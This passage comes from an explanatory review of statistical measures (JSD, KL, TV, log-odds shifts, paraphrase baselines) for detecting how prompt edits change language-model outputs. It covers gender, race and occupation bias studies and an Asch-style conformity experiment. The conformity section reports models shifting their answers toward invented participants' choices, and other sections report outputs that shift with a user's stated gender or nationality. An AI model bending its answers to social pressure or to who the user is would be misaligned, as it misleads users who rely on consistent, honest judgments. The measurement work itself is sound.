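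The choice of baseline changed the findings more than the choice of measure did. As an alternative baseline to paraphrasing, the researchers put a fixed sentence about a family member before the patient's description. Compared with this baseline, uncertain and colourful language both had significant effects in both models. But the added sentence changed far fewer tokens than those edits did, so the comparison does not separate the effect of an edit's style from that of its length. The two gender edits had no significant effect against either baseline.

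The result for colourful language is somewhat uncertain. A few of these edits rewrote so much text that GPT-5.2 could not produce a paraphrase of the same size, which makes the edit look stronger by comparison. Half of the paraphrases reached at least 97% of their target size, so Yang and colleagues doubt that this explains the result. A paraphrase can also accidentally change the medical meaning, which inflates the baseline and hides real effects. With only 100 patients, the experiment could have missed small effects too.

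### A shift of half a unit in log-odds

For their next experiment, Yang and colleagues chose a bias they expected to find, the association of men with higher-status jobs. They gave the model Qwen3-32B 4,472 biographies of male and female professors and nurses, and asked it to choose between the two occupations. They then swapped all the gendered words in each biography.

Besides the unsigned measures, they estimated a signed shift using each biography's log-odds of "professor" against "nurse". They calculated how far a swap to female moved the log-odds relative to a paraphrase, and treated a swap to male as having an equal and opposite effect.

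| Measure | Gender swap compared with paraphrase | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Changed answers | +0.7 percentage points | below 0.001 |
| JSD | +0.005 | about 10⁻¹⁵ |
| KL | +0.022 | about 2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Log-odds of "professor", swap to female | −0.5 | far below 10⁻²⁰ |

A shift of −0.5 in log-odds multiplies the odds of "professor" by 0.61. This is compatible with fewer than one extra changed answer in 100, because the same shift in log-odds can change a probability by very different amounts, depending on the starting probability.

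| Starting log-odds | Probability before | Probability after a shift of −0.5 | Difference | JSD, bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.38 | −0.12 | 0.011 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.82 | −0.06 | 0.006 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.989 | −0.004 | 0.0004 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.99993 | −0.00003 | 0.000003 |
| 15 | 0.9999997 | 0.9999995 | −0.0000002 | 0.00000002 |

At even odds, the shift costs "professor" 12 percentage points. At a log-odds of 15, it costs about two in ten million.

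Most of the biographies were far from even odds, since the logits had a standard deviation of about 15 to 20. If the logits followed a normal curve centred on zero, more than 70% of biographies would start at least five units from zero, where the shift changes the probability by less than half a percentage point. The model's top answer changes only if the biography starts within half a unit of zero and the shift moves it to the other side. The normal curve puts between 1.0% and 1.3% of biographies in this group, not far from the measured 0.7 points. The true share is probably lower, because most biographies clearly describe either a professor or a nurse.

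By the same rough calculation, a uniform shift of half a unit would give an average JSD of about 0.001, a fifth of the measured excess. The rest probably comes from biographies that moved by much more than half a unit, some towards "professor" and some towards "nurse". Movements in opposite directions cancel in the average log-odds shift but not in the JSD.

### Are JSD and KL better tests?

Yang and colleagues recommend JSD and KL as the main evidence that an edit has an effect, because a count of changed answers ignores any shift that leaves the top answer in place. Their results for a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, support this advice. On a separate set of 1,724 biographies, the gender swap changed only 0.3 percentage points more answers than paraphrasing did, or about five biographies. This difference was not significant (p = 0.093), so a researcher who counted only changed answers would have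 reported no clear bias. On the same biographies, JSD and KL both showed a significant effect (p-values of about 0.00002 and 0.0001), and the log-odds shift was −0.55.

They also ran simulations in which they knew the true effect. They started from the Llama models' real log-odds on the triage questions and added random noise to represent a paraphrase. To represent an edit, they added the same kind of noise plus another random shift whose typical size they controlled. They repeated each combination 1,000 times.

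JSD detected moderate effects reliably, but changed answers, mutual information and the phi coefficient detected them in only about 5% of runs, the rate expected from false positives alone. The difference was greatest for a question that the smaller model answered "yes" for 99 of the 100 patients. On that question, JSD and KL worked well, but mutual information and the phi coefficient never detected an effect of any size. When there was no true effect, the tests were significant in 4.3% of runs on average, so the greater sensitivity did not come from an excess of false positives.

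The simulations are strong evidence for using probabilities, but weaker evidence for using JSD in particular. They computed JSD and KL from the exact probabilities, but the other measures from one randomly drawn answer per prompt. Much of the advantage may come from this extra information rather than from the formulas. The simulations did not include TV, which also responds to shifts that leave the top answer unchanged. They also did not include an effect with a consistent direction, which the log-odds estimate detected most clearly in the occupation experiment.

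Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the tests also need token probabilities, which some commercial models do not provide and which mean little for free text.

#### Detectable but perhaps unimportant

A more sensitive test detects smaller effects, some of which may not matter to anyone who uses the model. In the occupation experiment, Yang and colleagues call the excess of 0.7 percentage points "significant but practically negligible" and say that a JSD of 0.005 is hard to interpret. They use the log-odds shift to describe the size and direction of the bias.

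But the log-odds shift can mislead in the opposite way. A shift of half a unit looks like a substantial bias, although it barely changed the probability for most biographies.

The p-value does not measure the practical size of a shift, because it depends on the number of questions. As a check for false alarms, the researchers raised each patient's age by one year and asked Llama-3.1-8B whether the patient was male. The average JSD was 0.004 higher than for paraphrases, which was not significant with 100 patients. In the occupation experiment, an excess of almost the same size, 0.005, had a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁵ with 4,472 biographies, though the task and model were different. KL narrowly reached significance in the age test (p = 0.046), which may well have been chance.

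Whether the occupation bias matters depends on how someone uses the output. A program that records only the model's top answer would label about seven more biographies in 1,000 differently after a gender swap than after a paraphrase. But for a biography at even odds, the average shift would lower the chance of "professor" from 50% to 38%. These uncertain cases are where a biased model could affect a decision, and they barely show in an average over thousands of clear cases. A study could avoid this by reporting the probability difference separately for prompts that start near even odds.

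### Large effects that did not exceed the baseline

The occupation experiment found a small but clear effect, whereas Yang and colleagues' audit of DiscrimEval, a 2023 benchmark for bias in high-stakes decisions, had the opposite outcome. They used 70 scenarios in which a model recommends "yes" or "no" for a person. They started with a white 60-year-old man and made 14 separate changes to his gender, race or age.

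Some of the raw effects were large. In Llama-3.1-70B, describing the person as Black raised the log-odds of "yes" by 1.00 on average, enough to move a probability from 0.50 to 0.73. Describing the person as non-binary raised them by 0.70, and an age of 100 lowered them by 0.72. But none of the 14 changes had a significantly larger effect than a paraphrase of the same size on any of the five measures. The smaller Llama model gave the same result. The original study had found similar patterns in Claude 2.0, an older Anthropic model. The audit did not test Claude, so it does not contradict that finding.

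The result does not rule out a consistent preference for one group, because none of the five measures records whether an answer moved towards "yes" or "no". Suppose every scenario starts at even odds, and changing the person's race always raises the log-odds of "yes" by 1. Paraphrases raise the log-odds by 1 in half the scenarios and lower them by 1 in the other half. The average JSD is the same for both, but only the change of race favours a group. Yang and colleagues did not apply their directional estimate here, because the 14 changes are separate categories rather than two opposite directions of one edit.

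Another of their experiments found that paraphrases can also push answers consistently in one direction. They repeated Q-Pain, a 2021 test of whether a model would deny pain treatment to patients of different races and genders. In GPT-2 Large, the average probability of denial differed significantly in five of 28 comparisons between groups. It differed significantly in 18 of 28 comparisons between a patient's description and its paraphrase, including four of the five that corresponded to a significant difference between groups.

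Two effects can both be significant and still differ in size, so these tests do not show how much race added beyond the paraphrase effect. A directional test that subtracted the paraphrase effect found no significant disadvantage for Black or Asian patients in GPT-2 Large or in two Qwen models. That test used only 50 patient descriptions, so it could detect only fairly consistent shifts.

### Agreement with a group

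*A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (Rajasekaran and Vasileiou, 2026) reports three measures for the same answers, so readers can see where the measures differ. The study adapts the psychologist Solomon Asch's experiment, in which people judged the length of lines after hearing others give the same wrong answer.

Six recent models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, completed ten sentences by choosing one of four words, two main options and two fillers. Each model first completed each sentence 100 times alone. It then did so 100 times after the prompt listed the answers of one, two, five or ten invented participants, who had all picked the main option that the model had chosen less often.

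The researchers measured the percentage-point change in this word's share of the answers, as well as TV and JSD over all four words. TV was within 0.02 of the size of that change in 1,564 of 1,584 comparisons, because nearly all the movement was between the two main options. The models chose a filler in only 583 of nearly 198,000 answers.

Thirteen of the 20 exceptions came from GPT-6 Sol's answers to one sentence, about the destruction of a rainforest. In the most extreme case, ten participants chose "necessary" and the model never did, with or without their answers in the prompt. The percentage-point shift was therefore zero, but TV was 0.21 because about a fifth of the model's answers had moved among the other three words. The JSD was only 0.03 bits, though a permutation test found the change significant. The zero shift is correct in that the model did not follow the group, but it misses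 the group's effect on the model's other choices, which TV measures. For some of the other exceptions, the change was not significant, so the TV may reflect only the bias of plug-in estimates.

JSD sometimes ordered the effects differently from the shift.

| Model and word chosen by the group | Participants | Share alone | Share with group | Shift, points | JSD, bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna, "isolation" | 5 | 30% | 72% | +42 | 0.13 |
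| GPT-6 Luna, "relentless" | 5 | 0% | 25% | +25 | 0.14 |
| GPT-6 Sol, "bashful" | 1 | 13% | 63% | +50 | 0.20 |
| GPT-6 Sol, "decayed" | 5 | 0% | 41% | +41 | 0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, "deserted" | 5 | 43% | 2% | −41 | 0.22 |

The group changed many more of GPT-6 Luna's answers with "isolation" than with "relentless", but the JSD was slightly higher for "relentless". The model had never chosen "relentless" when answering alone, so each appearance of the word is strong evidence that the prompt included a group. The same pattern holds for the two GPT-6 Sol questions.

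In the last row, Claude Sonnet 5.5 moved away from the group and almost stopped choosing "deserted". A reader who saw only the JSD of 0.22 could mistake this for strong conformity.

These disagreements do not affect the study's main finding. With ten participants, the average shift was 49 points when the group chose another word that the model often wrote unprompted. It was 30 points for a close synonym that the model had not written, 24 for a word with a partly similar meaning, and zero for a word with a very different meaning. Averaging the published JSD values ranks the four kinds of word in the same order, with averages of about 0.33, 0.19, 0.17 and zero.

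The zero does not rule out that the group influenced the odds of the very different words, because the models almost never chose those words when they answered alone. If a group raised the log-odds of such a word from −15 to −8, its probability would still be only 0.03%, and 100 answers would probably not include it. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou could not check for such shifts because they had no access to the models' probabilities.

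The study also has no paraphrase baseline. The questions with very different words partly make up for this, because the same kind of added text changed hardly any answers there. But the models were much more certain there, so those questions are not a fair test of how much neutral text would change the closer choices.

### Borrowers and albums

Garcia-Lorite and Merino tested the borrower classification, which has a correct answer, and the album question, which does not. For the classification, they tried five wordings of the question, 100 times each at three temperatures, and reported how often the model gave each category. They found that the wording had a strong effect, and that asking the model to review its calculation did not fix the errors and sometimes made them more common.

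They did not calculate TV or JSD for this task, but the choice would hardly have affected the ranking of the wordings. The only wrong answer they observed was "High risk". If the model gives it with probability e, its TV from a perfectly accurate model is e. The KL divergence of the perfect model from the real one is −ln(1 − e). This and the JSD both rise with e, so all three measures rank the wordings by their error rates. KL in the other direction is infinite for every wording that produces an error, so it cannot rank those wordings.

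The measures could diverge more on the album question, because a new prompt could lead the model to name albums it had not named before. For this question, Garcia-Lorite and Merino report both TV and JSD, based on 50 answers per prompt at each temperature. The two measures give conflicting results for the effect of the user's nationality.

| Temperature | TV, Nigerian | TV, American | JSD, Nigerian | JSD, American |
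|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.152 | 0.245 |
| 1.3 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.183 | 0.120 |
| 2.0 | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.146 | 0.127 |

Saying "I am American" had a larger effect than saying "I am nigerian" at every temperature when measured by TV, but a smaller effect at the two higher temperatures when measured by JSD.

The answers at a temperature of 1.3 explain the reversal. Without any information about the user, the model named *The Dark Side of the Moon* 88% of the time and *Abbey Road* 12% of the time. For an American user, *Abbey Road* rose to 46%, so most of the change was between two albums the model already named. For a Nigerian user, the published figures imply that *Abbey Road* disappeared and that albums absent from the baseline, including one by Fela Kuti, made up 24% of the answers. Fewer answers changed for the Nigerian user than for the American user, but the changes were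 much better evidence of which prompt the model had received.

The samples are small, so chance may have contributed to the order. The gap in TV at 1.3 is six answers out of 50, and an album that appears in none of the 50 baseline answers may still have a probability of a few per cent.

At a temperature of 0.8, "I am spanish" and "I am a female" had the same TV, 0.10, but different JSDs. The JSD was 0.014 for "I am spanish", which raised the share of *Abbey Road* from 10% to 20%, and 0.052 for "I am a female", which removed that album from the sample.

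The measures agreed on the order of stronger interventions. At every temperature, the shift was largest by both TV and JSD when the user said they disliked *The Dark Side of the Moon*, smaller when they said they disliked Pink Floyd, and smallest when they called the album overrated. At temperature 0.8, the TVs were 0.90, 0.72 and 0.16, and the JSDs were 0.769, 0.444 and 0.032.

The experiment has no paraphrase baseline, but another of its prompts, "I love music", gives a rough idea of how far a bland remark can shift the outputs. At a temperature of 0.8, it had the same TV and JSD as "I am a female", because both led the model to name *The Dark Side of the Moon* every time. At the two higher temperatures, "I love music" had the larger effect by both measures. It is not a true paraphrase, because it adds some information about the user, but the comparison gives little reason to attribute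 the effect of "I am a female" to gender.

How the researchers presented the information mattered even more. In the main experiment, they sent the sentence about the user as a separate message before the question. When they put the sentence about being Nigerian and the question in one prompt, at a temperature of 2.0, all 300 answers named the same album.
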